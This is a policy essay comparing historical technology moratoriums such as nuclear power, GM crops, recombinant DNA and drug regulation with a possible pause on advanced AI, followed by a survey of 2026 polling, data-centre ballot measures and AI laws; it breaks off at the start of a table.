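*The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*, by Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha, estimates the cost of Germany's decision. They trained a machine-learning model on hourly power plant records to predict how each plant would have run without the closures that followed Fukushima. Coal plants and imports replaced most of the lost electricity. The 2019 version of the paper estimated that the additional air pollution killed about 1,100 people a year and put the total cost at $12 billion a year. The 2022 version lowered the cost estimate to between €3 billion and €8 billion. Both figures are far higher than what they think Germany gained from a lower risk of accidents and less waste.

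Jarvis and colleagues inferred those deaths from the change in pollution and from earlier research on how pollution affects mortality. They also assumed that Germany would have built as much wind and solar power without the phase-out. If the phase-out led Germany to build more, it caused fewer deaths than they estimated.

Matthew Neidell, Shinsuke Uchida and Marcella Veronesi studied cold-weather deaths in Japan, where every reactor stopped after Fukushima. Utilities burned imported fuel instead and raised electricity prices, by more than a third in some regions, so people used less. Neidell and colleagues compared regions with larger and smaller price rises and estimated that the higher prices caused at least 1,280 additional deaths in cold weather between 2011 and 2014. The estimate covers only the 21 largest cities, which have 28 per cent of the population.

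Japan's government has attributed one death to radiation from Fukushima, although more than 2,000 people, most of them old, died from the strain of the evacuation and its aftermath. The estimate by Neidell and colleagues leaves out deaths from air pollution. It could be too high if the regions where prices rose most also differed in other ways, such as having stronger campaigns to save energy.

Both studies measure the loss of nuclear plants that already existed, so the German and Japanese closures are easier to assess than a ban on advanced AI would be.

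### The revival in late 2026

The American rules have started to loosen. Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Contested Hearing Rule, Targets Six-Month Resolution for Simplest Cases* (2026) describes a change to licence hearings that follows from the ADVANCE Act of 2024 and an executive order of 2025. Disputed hearings often used to take years. The NRC now aims to finish most of them in about a year, partly by starting them while its staff are still reviewing the application. Applicants must still meet the same safety standards. A much broader overhaul is still a proposal, according to Law360's *NRC Targets Red Tape In Broad Overhaul Of Reactor Regs*.

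The NRC is also approving new designs faster. In November it allowed X-energy and Dow Chemical to build four small reactors in Texas, after a review that took less than 18 months (Martucci, 2026, *Another novel nuclear project gets green light to start construction*). It was the third permit of the year for an advanced reactor, by the NRC's count (NRC, 2026). But Dow probably won't decide whether to go ahead before 2028, and no small modular reactor operates commercially in the United States yet (Udinmwen, 2026, *US regulators authorize four modular reactors at an industrial site*).

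Three closed plants may return sooner. All three shut before their licences expired, largely because their electricity was considered too expensive, according to *US is reviving shuttered nuclear plants to meet growing electricity demand* (McDermott, 2026).

| Plant | Closed | Why | Planned return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Palisades, Michigan | 2022 | Its owner left the nuclear business | By March 2027 |
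| Crane, on Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania | 2019 | It was losing money and the state refused a subsidy | 2027, selling power to Microsoft |
| Duane Arnold, Iowa | 2020 | Wind and other sources were cheaper | Early 2029, with Google |

Palisades is the furthest along. By 30 November its operator had loaded all 204 fuel assemblies and closed the reactor but still had to test the safety systems and start the nuclear reaction, according to World Nuclear News' *Palisades enters cold shutdown on road to restart* (2026). Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists told McDermott that the owners of the three plants aren't spending enough on safety. Jack Spencer of the Heritage Foundation objects to the federal loans of up to $4.4 billion because he thinks projects with such eager customers don't need them.

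New large reactors will take much longer. *Trump administration announces $17.5 billion in loans* (McDermott and Daly, 2026) reports a plan to buy parts for ten reactors, which would start construction by 2030 and produce power in the mid-2030s. The administration's main reason is demand from data centres, which used 4 to 5 per cent of American electricity in 2024 and could use nearly three times that share by 2028. Several states still restrict or forbid new nuclear plants.

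The stagnation lasts longer for a country that wants to build a fleet again than for one that wants to reopen a closed plant. If Palisades starts on schedule, it will have been shut for about five years, and it can return only because nobody had taken an irreversible step in dismantling it. By the mid-2030s, more than 55 years will have passed since American utilities last ordered reactors in large numbers, and an earlier attempt at a revival produced only the two reactors at Vogtle.

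Fear did fade in that time. Gallup found that 44 per cent of Americans favoured nuclear power in 2016 and 61 per cent in 2025. But the timing of the revival is due more to customers who will pay extra for reliable electricity. This is mildly encouraging about AI, because it suggests that a restraint weakens once people lose enough by giving up the technology. It is less encouraging that permission to build reactors did not bring back the ability to build them. Vogtle opened years late and billions of dollars over budget, and the government now hopes that building a series of ten reactors will restore the supply chain and the skills.

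### Where the comparison with AI fails

A country that stopped building nuclear reactors could burn coal or gas instead, and most voters would never notice the difference. AI has no equally good substitute, so a country that stopped developing it while others continued would probably feel the loss sooner.

Nuclear power is also much more expensive to enter. The two reactors at Vogtle cost more than $30 billion. *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* argues that human-level AI should eventually be possible with a training run of about 10^24 operations, which cost around $1 million in 2023. Today's frontier models need far more computation than that, as well as enormous data centres that are about as easy to find as power stations. So for now, a government could restrict frontier AI somewhat as it restricts reactors.

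A ban on AI would need active enforcement, and that would get harder every year. AI gets cheaper even when the leading developers stand still, provided that somebody keeps improving chips and algorithms. American reactors, by contrast, became more expensive as companies built more of them, and the industry forgot how to build them during the long pause. A ban on reactors can therefore last with little effort to maintain it.

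A technology's military value also affects whether a state will give it up. Germany gave up its power stations without giving up any weapons, and the United States kept building reactors for submarines and aircraft carriers throughout the civilian slump. Governments could separate civilian from military uses because a power station is little use in battle. But the same AI model can answer a customer's questions and look for weaknesses in an enemy's computers, so a state that gave up advanced AI would have to trust its rivals to do the same. It might exempt its own armed forces, and development would then continue in secret.

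Finally, a trained AI model can be copied, unlike a reactor. When Germany dismantles a reactor, it can replace it only by building another, which takes as much concrete, skilled labor and time as the first. A model is a file, so a government that ordered its deletion would have to be sure that no copy survived anywhere.

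## Gene technology, cloning and medicines: which restraints ended and which stayed

Most of the moratoriums on Barnett's list come from biology. Some ended within months and others have lasted for decades, so comparing them may help explain what makes a restraint temporary.

### The recombinant DNA moratorium

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to cut DNA from one organism and join it to another's. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, planned to put DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Colleagues worried that the altered bacteria might escape and infect people, so Berg postponed the experiment. In July 1974, he and ten other scientists published a letter asking researchers everywhere to postpone experiments that would give bacteria new toxins, new antibiotic resistance or DNA from animal viruses. Nobody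 could enforce the request, but scientists seem to have complied.

The letter also called for an international meeting, which took place in February 1975 at the Asilomar conference grounds in California. According to the Embryo Project Encyclopedia, participants met to discuss how to manage the risk that researchers would unintentionally create deadly pathogens. They agreed to match the precautions to the estimated danger. Physical containment ranged from ordinary good practice to sealed laboratories with airlocks. Biological containment meant using weakened bacteria that could hardly survive outside the laboratory. Riskier experiments needed more of both, and the riskiest remained off limits. The moratorium ended for most of the work after seven months.

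The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the largest public funder of American medical research, turned this scheme into detailed guidelines in June 1976. The guidelines were harder to loosen than the moratorium had been to end. They lacked a good procedure for revision, so a proposal to relax them could look like an attempt to break them. An activist health secretary and members of Congress who seemed ready to create a new regulator may have slowed revision further. In Cambridge, Massachusetts, the city council held up Harvard's riskier experiments for several months. But the NIH began to relax the guidelines at the end of the 1970s and relaxed them rapidly in the early 1980s, at about the same time as other industrial countries relaxed theirs. The whole episode probably delayed research by two or three years at most.

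The moratorium ended quickly partly because the people who asked for it wanted to do the experiments themselves. They had also stopped in order to hold a meeting, which gave the pause a natural end.

The rules that followed let scientists study the danger, and they found that the laboratory strain of *E. coli* did badly in the human gut. In one NIH experiment, researchers put DNA from a mouse tumour virus into bacteria and gave the bacteria to mice. These mice were far less likely to become infected than mice exposed to the virus itself. Researchers could not have run this test if Asilomar had forbidden all such work until somebody proved it safe. Scientists also made a valuable product, human insulin, in bacteria in 1978, and American regulators approved it for diabetics in 1982.

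### Europe's halt on modified crops

Europe officially ended its halt on approving genetically modified (GM) crops in 2004, but European farmers still grow hardly any. The halt began in the late 1990s, when mad cow disease had shaken people's trust in food regulators. Howse and Horn (2009), in *European Communities*, describe it as a political decision by member states to approve no more GM organisms until they had agreed on a stricter system. The member states passed no law to impose the halt.

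The United States, Canada and Argentina complained to the World Trade Organization (WTO) about the European halt in biotech approvals, which they dated from October 1998. The European side "categorically denied" that it existed. In 2006 a WTO panel ruled that a general de facto moratorium had lasted from June 1999 to August 2003, and that approvals had been unduly delayed for 24 of the 27 products in dispute, according to USTR's *Measures Affecting the Approval and Marketing of Biotech Products*. The panel rejected most of the other complaints about the moratorium and objected mainly to the delay, so governments can still be strict as long as they reach decisions without undue delay.

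By then the halt had ended. On 19 May 2004 the European Commission approved a pest-resistant sweet corn made by the Swiss company Syngenta, after a committee of member states and then their ministers had failed to decide (Scott, in *Euro GM moratorium ends*). New rules on labelling and tracing GM food had just taken effect, so the condition for ending the halt had been met more or less as planned. The trade complaint probably added some pressure, but the ruling came two years after the approval and so could not have caused it.

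Syngenta then chose not to sell the corn. A company director said the approval had "no financial impact", according to Times Higher Education's *Syngenta decides not to market GM product in the EU after all*. Shoppers didn't want GM food, and the new labels made it easy to avoid.

Farming changed even less. Guerrero (2025), in *Biotechnology and Other New Production Technologies Annual*, a report for the US Department of Agriculture, notes that the EU lets farmers grow only one GM crop, MON810, a corn that resists an insect that bores into the plant. Spanish farmers have planted it since 1998 and now grow about 95 per cent of the EU's total, on almost 70,000 hectares, while Portugal grows the rest. A 2015 directive let each country ban cultivation on its own territory, and most have banned it in all or part of theirs. Guerrero describes MON810 as obsolete and expects no new GM crops from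 Spain within five years, because companies see little point in developing plants they may never be allowed to sell.

Europe could sustain this because it kept importing GM crops. Spain's livestock farms depend on modified soybeans from Brazil, Argentina and the United States. In December 2025 the Commission authorised or renewed four more GM crops for import but not for cultivation. The decision fell to the Commission because member states could not reach a large enough majority for or against (European Commission's *Commission authorises and renews use of four safe genetically modified crops* (2025)). They were deadlocked much as they had been over the sweet corn 21 years earlier.

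The EU is about to loosen its rules for some plants made with newer methods. In 2018 its highest court ruled that plants made with new gene-editing techniques fall under the old GM law. The European Commission proposed separate rules in 2023, and Parliament and the member states adopted them on 17 June 2026. The new rules cover plants whose own DNA has been changed at a chosen point, and plants given a gene from another plant they could breed with. If conventional breeding could have produced the same changes, the law will treat the plant much like any other crop. More extensively modified plants stay under stricter rules, as ISAAA's *European Parliament Approves New Rules for Genomic Techniques in Agriculture* (2026) explains.

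Europe's new rules apply from 17 July 2028, ten years after the court's decision. They loosen the restraint on a new technology that resembles ordinary breeding, but keep it for crops that contain genes from unrelated species, the technology that frightened people in the 1990s.

### What the delay of Golden Rice cost

Golden Rice contains two added genes that make the grain produce beta-carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A. Vitamin A deficiency blinds 250,000 to 500,000 children a year, and more than half of them die within a year of losing their sight. Researchers had a prototype in 1999, but no country let farmers plant Golden Rice until the Philippines did in 2021.

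Wesseler and Zilberman (2014), in *The economic power of the Golden Rice opposition*, estimate that India lost about 1.4 million life years because Golden Rice was delayed by ten years. These are years of healthy life lost to early death, illness or disability, so the figure is not a count of deaths. India loses some 2.3 million life years annually to vitamin A deficiency. Under a deliberately pessimistic assumption, Golden Rice would save 204,000 of them each year, or about 9 per cent. That is 2.04 million over ten years, or 1.4 million after discounting later benefits at 3 per cent a year and allowing for farmers to adopt the seed gradually.

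The economists also asked what could make a government wait. They valued a life year at only $500, which still made the rice worth about $2.76 billion to India after costs of $20 million. They then supposed that officials feared some large, irreversible harm and were waiting to learn whether the fear was justified. Waiting makes sense only if the feared harm is at least

N × (r + (1 − q)h) ÷ (r + h)

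where N is the net benefit of the rice, r is the discount rate, h is the chance per year of getting an answer, and q is the probability that the fear turns out to be unfounded. With an answer expected in ten years (h = 0.1) and even odds (q = 0.5), the threshold is about $1.7 billion, or 85 times the cost of introducing the rice.

The threshold falls as h rises, because waiting costs less when an answer is close. Wesseler and Zilberman conclude that opponents gain most by raising new doubts just before a decision. Such doubts could plausibly prolong a temporary restraint even if they were false. But the $1.7 billion reflects what officials feared only if they reasoned as the model assumes and the rice was ready for them to approve.

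Critics dispute the second assumption. In *No clear path for Golden Rice to reach consumers* (Washington University in St. Louis, 2020), the anthropologist Glenn Davis Stone and the rice researcher Dominic Glover call the idea that Golden Rice was basically ready in 2002 "silly". Breeders at the International Rice Research Institute in the Philippines received the first seeds in 2001 and were running field trials by 2008. More than 14 years after they started, their best varieties still yielded less than otherwise identical rice, according to The Ecologist's *Golden rice*.

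Stone and Glover also interviewed over 115 Filipino rice farmers and doubted that the rice would reach the children who need it. Many of those children's families have no farmland, and most commercial farmers would have little reason to grow it. The Philippines had meanwhile halved childhood vitamin A deficiency with ordinary nutrition programmes.

Wesseler and Zilberman (2016), in *Golden Rice*, reply that regulation was one reason the breeding took so long. Regulators approve each insertion of the genes separately, so developing many side by side would have been very expensive. Breeders instead picked one and crossed it into local varieties. Wesseler and Zilberman add that they studied India because the deficiency persists there.

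The reply is fair, but it doesn't justify blaming regulation for the whole decade. The annual figure is more useful than the total. If rules and protests caused three of the ten lost years and technical problems caused the rest, rules and protests would account for roughly 600,000 lost life years in India, before discounting. That would still be a terrible loss from delaying a crop with no demonstrated danger.

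In April 2024 the Philippines stopped Golden Rice again when its Court of Appeals revoked the permit to grow it, after a petition by Greenpeace and a local farmers' group. The court cited a lack of "full scientific certainty" about the effects on the environment. In December 2025 the Supreme Court was still reviewing the decision, which also stopped a pest-resistant eggplant (Manila Bulletin's *Philippines' genetically engineered crops development in limbo* (2025)). Filipino farmers had 741,000 hectares of modified corn by then. Farmers and seed companies supported the corn, whereas Golden Rice would benefit small children most.

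### Cloning, edited embryos and dangerous viruses

Scottish scientists announced the birth of Dolly, a cloned sheep, in February 1997. Within a year, nineteen European countries had signed an agreement to ban human cloning, and many other countries later passed their own bans. The United States never adopted a federal ban, but no one is known to have produced a cloned child there or anywhere else. Legal bans are only part of the reason. Cloning was also unreliable, with Dolly the only lamb born from 277 attempts, and very few people want a clone.

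Editing the DNA of embryos is more tempting to parents, because it might spare their descendants an inherited disease. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited to try to make them resistant to HIV. Scientists condemned him, and a Chinese court sent him to prison for three years. A 2020 survey by the bioethicist Françoise Baylis and her colleagues found that 75 of the 96 countries with a relevant policy prohibited starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo, and that none explicitly permitted it. In *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, Barnett is unsure whether governments will ever lift such bans, unless they become unable to enforce them.

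Katja Grace, who founded the research group AI Impacts, finds this encouraging. In her 2022 essay "Let's think about slowing down AI", she observes that countries barely pursue human genetic engineering, even though it could make them more competitive and they have no explicit agreement to abstain. A shared moral norm seems to hold them back. But the benefit to a country would take a generation to arrive, so the norm hasn't yet been tested by a government that expected to fall behind within a few years.

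Gain-of-function research on viruses has a less settled history. In January 2012, scientists announced a voluntary 60-day halt to some work on bird flu after two teams had made the virus spread between ferrets. The halt ended up lasting a year. In October 2014, after a series of accidents at government laboratories, the White House stopped funding gain-of-function experiments on influenza, SARS and MERS. The pause initially covered 21 projects, and the NIH later exempted about half of them.

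Officials lifted that pause in December 2017 and replaced it with case-by-case review, so Barnett counts it among the moratoriums that soon ended. But a restraint can return after it ends, particularly if nobody has settled the original argument. In May 2025, President Trump ordered a new halt to federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research, when many people suspected that such work had caused the Covid pandemic.

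### Valuable technologies that people declined to pursue

AI Impacts has looked for cases where people held back from a technology despite strong incentives to develop or use it. In a 2023 summary of the project's early findings, Rick Korzekwa discusses three cases that his colleague Jeffrey Heninger studied: nuclear power, geoengineering (deliberately altering the climate, for instance by reflecting sunlight) and human challenge trials, in which researchers infect volunteers to test a vaccine. Korzekwa estimates the value at stake at hundreds of billions to trillions of dollars.

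These cases weaken the objection that people only give up technologies they never much wanted. But Korzekwa cautions that nobody knows who could have captured the value. A vaccine that arrives three months early may be worth a trillion dollars to the world but only a small fraction of that to the company that makes it. AI companies can charge for what they build, so they have more reason to resist restraints.

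He also thinks scientists have unusual influence over a technology while it is young. Asilomar is a good example. He thinks blocking a technology's use can slow its development for a long time, because it stops getting cheaper. Nuclear reactors and genetically modified seeds in Europe are good examples of this.

Grace's list includes vaccines against group A streptococcus, a bacterium that kills about 500,000 people a year. In a small American trial in the 1960s, several vaccinated children developed rheumatic fever, a disease the vaccine was supposed to prevent. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) prohibited such vaccines in 1979 and dropped the rule only in the mid-2000s. The rule discouraged research, but American researchers ran a small trial before the repeal, so Grace's description of it as a ban on human trials is slightly too strong. Most of the deaths occur in poor countries,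 so Western companies had little reason to push for repeal.

### Medicines: lives saved and drugs lost

The best argument for restraint in medicine is thalidomide, a sedative that a West German company began selling in 1957. Doctors gave it to pregnant women for morning sickness, and more than 10,000 babies were born with severe defects, often with shortened or missing limbs. In the United States, the FDA reviewer Frances Kelsey held up the application to sell it for over a year because she found the safety evidence inadequate. The United States had 17 known cases, mostly from samples that the manufacturer had given to doctors.

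Congress responded in 1962 with a law requiring companies to prove that a new drug works before selling it. That requirement didn't address the failure in Europe very directly, since thalidomide was an effective sedative and American law already required evidence of safety. But the new law also ended automatic approval for drugs when the FDA failed to object in time.

In 1973 the economist Sam Peltzman estimated how many new drugs would have appeared after 1962 without the law, based on how the number had followed the size of the market before then. The result was about 41 a year, close to the earlier average, but the actual number was 16. Peltzman attributed the whole difference to the law. He found little sign that it had kept out many useless drugs, and estimated that its net effect on patients was like a 5 to 10 per cent tax on all the drugs they bought.

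Later work makes that look too harsh. The number of new drugs had begun to fall before 1962, and it fell in other countries too. In 1978, Henry Grabowski, John Vernon and Lacy Glenn Thomas compared the United States with Britain, where the rules were looser. They found that the productivity of drug research fell about sixfold in America and threefold in Britain during the 1960s. If American productivity would otherwise have fallen as much as Britain's, American regulation still had a large effect, roughly halving the productivity of research there.

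Peltzman also seems to have underestimated the benefits. When the FDA had experts review about 3,400 products approved before 1962, they found that more than 1,000 were ineffective. Patients had been paying for these drugs, and some had presumably taken them instead of something that worked.

The requirement to prove effectiveness has lasted more than sixty years, but the delays have varied. In the late 1980s people with AIDS protested outside the FDA's headquarters because they would die before the usual trials finished. The FDA gave them earlier access to experimental drugs, and in 1992 it began approving some medicines on preliminary evidence of benefit. A law passed that year let the agency charge companies fees and hire more reviewers, which made decisions much faster. Thalidomide itself returned in 1998 as a treatment for a complication of leprosy, with strict controls to keep it from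 pregnant women.

AIDS patients could organise because they knew which drugs they were waiting for. People who would have benefited from a medicine that no company ever developed don't know who they are, so they rarely protest. The same would be true of most people who lost out because of a halt to AI.

### How often the alarm was false

The European Environment Agency's 2013 report *Late Lessons from Early Warnings* is mostly about dangers that governments ignored for too long, but in one chapter Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner examined 88 cases that critics had called false alarms. They judged that in only four had regulators acted against a risk that turned out to be nonexistent or trivial: the American swine flu campaign of 1976, restrictions on the sweetener saccharin, limits on irradiating food, and measures against a disease of corn.

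In most of the other cases, the risk was real, the science was still unsettled, or regulators had never acted on the alarm. This is good evidence that people who complain about needless panic often choose poor examples. The list came from critics' claims, not from a sample of regulations, so it doesn't show that only 4 in 88 precautions are mistakes.

Hansen and Tickner also tested only whether the danger was real. A restriction can be a mistake even when the danger is real, and that kind of mistake matters most here. Closing Germany's reactors would not count as a response to a false alarm, because reactors can melt down, but the coal that replaced them probably killed far more people than they would have. A ban on superintelligence could likewise respond to a real danger and still last too long.

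### The cases compared

| Case | Trigger | Form of restraint | Duration | How it ended | Demand for the product | Could rivals proceed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | Scientists' own warnings | Voluntary moratorium, then graded rules | 7 months; strict rules until the early 1980s | Containment rules replaced it, then loosened | High | Yes, but few did at first |
| GM crop approvals, EU | Distrust after food scares | Political refusal to approve | 5 to 6 years | Stricter law | High for animal feed, low for food | Yes |
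| GM crop cultivation, EU | The same | Deadlock, then national bans | Since 1998 | Continues; easier rules for edited plants from 2028 | Low outside a few regions | Yes |
| Golden Rice, Philippines | Environmental lawsuit | Court order | Since 2024 | In force in December 2025 | Disputed | Yes |
| Human cloning | Dolly the sheep | National bans and stigma | Since the late 1990s | Continues | Very low | In some countries |
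| Heritable genome editing | Fear of designer babies, later the 2018 births | National bans and stigma | Decades in some countries | Continues | Low so far | In a few countries |
| Gain-of-function research, US | Laboratory accidents | Halt to federal funding | 3 years | Case-by-case review; new halt in 2025 | Low outside research | Yes |
| Strep A vaccines, US | Harm in a small trial | Ban on the ingredient | About 27 years | FDA repealed it | High need, few paying customers | Yes |
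| New medicines, US | Thalidomide | Proof of effectiveness | Since 1962 | Continues, with faster reviews | Very high | Yes |
| Nuclear power, Germany | Fukushima, after decades of protest | Legal phase-out | Since 2002, weakened in 2010–11 | Continues | High, but with substitutes | Yes |

In every row of the table, someone outside the restraint could proceed, at least in a few places, yet most of the restraints lasted. Rivals' freedom to proceed therefore doesn't explain why some restraints ended and others stayed. Bostrom's argument that outsiders limit how long a pause can last needs the extra condition that the outsiders' progress hurts the country that abstains. Europe could limit that harm by importing GM soybeans, and Germany could do so by burning coal instead of using nuclear power.

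Demand seems to matter more, but mainly when the people who want the product are organised and know what they are missing. Such people helped to loosen the rules on recombinant DNA and medicines. Golden Rice and a strep vaccine were also badly needed, but by people with little money or influence. Gain-of-function research doesn't fit this pattern, because its pause ended after three years with hardly any public demand for the work.

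Permanent rules replaced three of the four halts: the recombinant DNA moratorium, the European halt on approvals and the American funding pause of 2014. The fourth, the strep rule, ended without a replacement and lasted the longest. This suggests that a halt is easier to lift when officials have rules to replace it, though four cases are too few to be confident.

The choice of cases biases these results. The cases are well known because somebody imposed a restraint and others argued about it, so technologies that frightened people but were never restricted are missing, as are ideas that researchers quietly dropped. Several cases come from lists that Barnett and Grace compiled to make a point about AI. The count also depends on how cases are divided, because European GM crops would be a single lasting restraint if approvals and cultivation shared a row. The restraints still in force may also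 end. The cloning bans look permanent after almost thirty years, but the strep rule, which eventually ended, would have looked permanent after twenty-five.

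## Whether fear is restraining AI now

By December 2026 most Americans thought AI was developing too fast, yet no American or European law limited how capable a model could be. The toughest restrictions that voters had passed were on data centres, which drew complaints largely about electricity bills, water and pollution.

### What Americans tell pollsters

In the Economist/YouGov poll of 9–11 May 2026, YouGov (2026) found that 71 per cent of Americans thought AI was moving too fast. In a second poll three weeks later, YouGov (2026) found that 65 per cent did. The drop may not mean that anyone changed their mind, because the answers in the first poll add up to 100 per cent, which leaves no room for people who weren't sure, while those in the second add up to only 88.

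*Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (Pew Research Center, 2026) gives a similar result for February. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) gives another from late September, when the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC interviewed 2,140 adults. Pew and AP-NORC recruit their panels at random, whereas YouGov uses volunteers and weights the results.

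| Poll (2026) | Wording | Too fast | About right | Too slow | Too fast, among people with an opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center, 17–23 February | AI is "advancing" | 63% | 19% | 2% | 75% |
| YouGov, 9–11 May | The pace of AI development | 71% | 27% | 2% | 71% |
| YouGov, 29 May–1 June | AI is "advancing" | 65% | 22% | 1% | 74% |
| AP-NORC, 24–28 September | AI technology in the US is "developing" | 64% | 27% | 8% | 65% |

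The September figure is the lowest among people with an opinion, although the heads of the biggest laboratories had called for a slower pace less than two weeks earlier. Four polls by three organisations can't show a small change, but they don't suggest a sharp rise in alarm.

More Americans want AI companies to slow down than to stop. Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, gave American adults four options for what AI companies should do. 47 per cent wanted them to slow down, while 30 per cent wanted them to stop developing powerful systems until somebody can evaluate their safety. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reported the same preference that month.

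Other wordings produce much more support for a halt. In a survey of 2,000 adults by the Future of Life Institute (2025), just under two-thirds supported an immediate pause until developers prove that advanced AI is safe. But nearly three-quarters supported slow, heavily regulated development, so at least about a third must have supported both. In the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority*, 82 per cent of 1,007 likely voters agreed that companies should not build smarter-than-human AI until they can show that it can be controlled. However, the AI Policy Institute campaigns for regulation, and people tend to agree with statements that pollsters read to them. Quinnipiac's 30 per cent is probably a better guide to how many people would choose a halt over something milder.

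### Fear of catastrophe and other complaints

In the Quinnipiac University poll, 73 per cent of respondents were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, though most of them don't seem to expect it. When YouGov showed people Yudkowsky's claim, without naming him, that everyone on Earth will die if anybody builds a superintelligence, 22 per cent agreed and 50 per cent disagreed. Quinnipiac also found that 52 per cent worried more about people using AI to do harm than about AI agents acting on their own, while 33 per cent worried more about the agents.

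Fear of extinction is also becoming more partisan. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, the share of liberals concerned about it rose from 42 per cent in 2023 to 61 per cent in 2026, while the share of conservatives barely changed, from 45 to 44 per cent.

People worry at least as much about jobs. In early May, 51 per cent told YouGov they were very or somewhat worried that AI would replace jobs their families depend on. Of the very worried, 74 per cent were pessimistic about AI's long-term effects, compared with 35 per cent of those who weren't worried at all. Ortutay and Sanders (2026) report in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* that about eight in ten adults want the government to give high priority to keeping AI under human control, and nearly as many say the same about protecting workers. A Minnesota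 truck driver they interviewed fears a line of self-driving trucks on his motorway, which alignment research would not prevent.

Children's safety is another separate complaint. *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (November 2026), by the law firm WilmerHale, lists children's use of chatbots among the issues on which candidates of both parties campaigned, along with lost jobs and utility bills. A California law already requires operators of companion chatbots to tell users that they are talking to a machine and to have a plan for users who mention suicide. A rule like that changes a product without slowing the research behind it.

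Opposition to data centres is mostly local. YouGov found that 60 per cent of Americans would oppose one in their community and 24 per cent would support it. A company might satisfy many of these opponents by paying for its own power and using less water. That would not reassure people who fear that AI will cause human extinction, but both groups can vote for the same ban.

### The data-centre votes

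Voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centres on 3 November 2026, and the industry lost 40, according to a CNBC count reported in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). Its only win was in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected extra reviews for industrial projects.

*Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) reports that everywhere else voters banned construction or halted every planned facility. *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) gives less dramatic details. Five Ohio towns approved outright bans, and four others banned only centres using more than 25 megawatts. Some of the votes in Illinois and New Jersey were advisory, and a town in Wisconsin now requires voters to approve any development costing more than $450 million.

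Still, the opposition was strong. Mahoney reports that 77 per cent of voters opposed the data centres and that citizens started more than half of the measures. An organiser in Florida said utility bills and data centres came up almost every time he knocked on a door. Betz (2026), in *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message*, mentions electricity costs, land use and local control.

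So these votes are weak evidence of fear-driven restraint, since many people would presumably also object to a steelworks that raised their bills. The votes could still slow AI. In *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, Hashim (2026) quotes a Goldman Sachs warning that short-term moratoriums could affect about 45 per cent of the planned expansion in American data-centre capacity. But a delayed centre can open later or somewhere else, including in the thousands of American towns that haven't voted on the subject.

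A data-centre ban is also a clumsy way to restrain dangerous AI. Companies use the same buildings to train new models and to run existing ones, so a shortage would affect a hospital's diagnostic software as well as a superintelligence project. A laboratory short of capacity might well keep its training runs and ration its customers' access.

### A landslide in which AI played some part

Democrats won both houses of Congress in the November elections, but accounts differ on how much AI had to do with it. The Information's *Six Ways the Blue Wave Could Shake Up AI, Crypto and Tech* attributes the victories at least partly to voters' anxiety about technology, whereas Hashim thinks AI decided few votes outside some local races and ballot measures. An NBC exit poll cited by Gage (2026), in *The AI factions*, found that 56 per cent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor,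 though people can call an issue a major factor even if it didn't change their vote.

Gage also counts $72.3 million in spending by political groups focused on AI. Groups that wanted tighter rules spent $44.4 million of it. Two of these groups targeted 11 candidates, all of whom lost, but the election was a landslide, so it is hard to know how much the spending contributed to their defeats.

The new Congress will be more willing to regulate. Democratic congresswoman Lori Trahan argues in *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them* (2026) that her party can't wait until 2028 to deliver guardrails. But Irwin, Hashim and Ford expect the party to divide, because many different kinds of Democrat won (*Will Democrats splinter on AI?*, 2026). President Trump opposes a slowdown because he fears it would give China an advantage, and the Democrats are well short of the two-thirds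 majorities needed to override his veto.

In Texas, a temporary halt is possible sooner. Ruddock (2026) reports in *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* that Gina Hinojosa, now the governor-elect, had called for a moratorium on data centres until the legislature could meet and pass restrictions. Similar halts in the biology cases did end.

### State and European rules

California's law on frontier AI took effect in January 2026. It applies mainly to companies with revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10^26 operations. They must publish a safety plan and report serious incidents to the state, but the state can't refuse them permission to train or release a model. New York's legislature passed a stricter bill in 2025 that would have forbidden companies to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul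 negotiated a version much closer to California's before she signed it.

The European Union's AI Act limits deployment. It bans some uses, such as social scoring, and lets the European Commission order a company to withdraw a dangerous general-purpose model from the European market. Companies with the largest models can train whatever they like as long as they assess and reduce serious risks.

The AI Act's strictest everyday requirements, which cover "high-risk" uses such as software that screens job applicants, were due to start in August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying them until December 2027, or August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices. Parliament and the member states both backed later dates. A few months before the Commission's proposal, Colorado's legislators had delayed the start of the state's law on AI in hiring, lending and housing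 from February to June 2026.

These postponements are evidence that AI rules can loosen as well as tighten. In both places, legislators adopted a broad law, then postponed its main duties before they applied, after hearing from companies that couldn't comply in time.

### The White House accord and the Paris Call

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, with President Trump on 29 September 2026. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, December 2026) reports that the companies have agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year, and that minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. An auditor can find that a company broke its own rules, but nothing announced so far limits what the company may build.

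The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security followed on 9 November, backed by six countries and ten companies. The Next Web, in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (November 2026), reports that the call promises outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents. It sets no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

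| Measure | Limits capability? | Limits deployment? | Requires disclosure or checks? |
|---|---|---|---|
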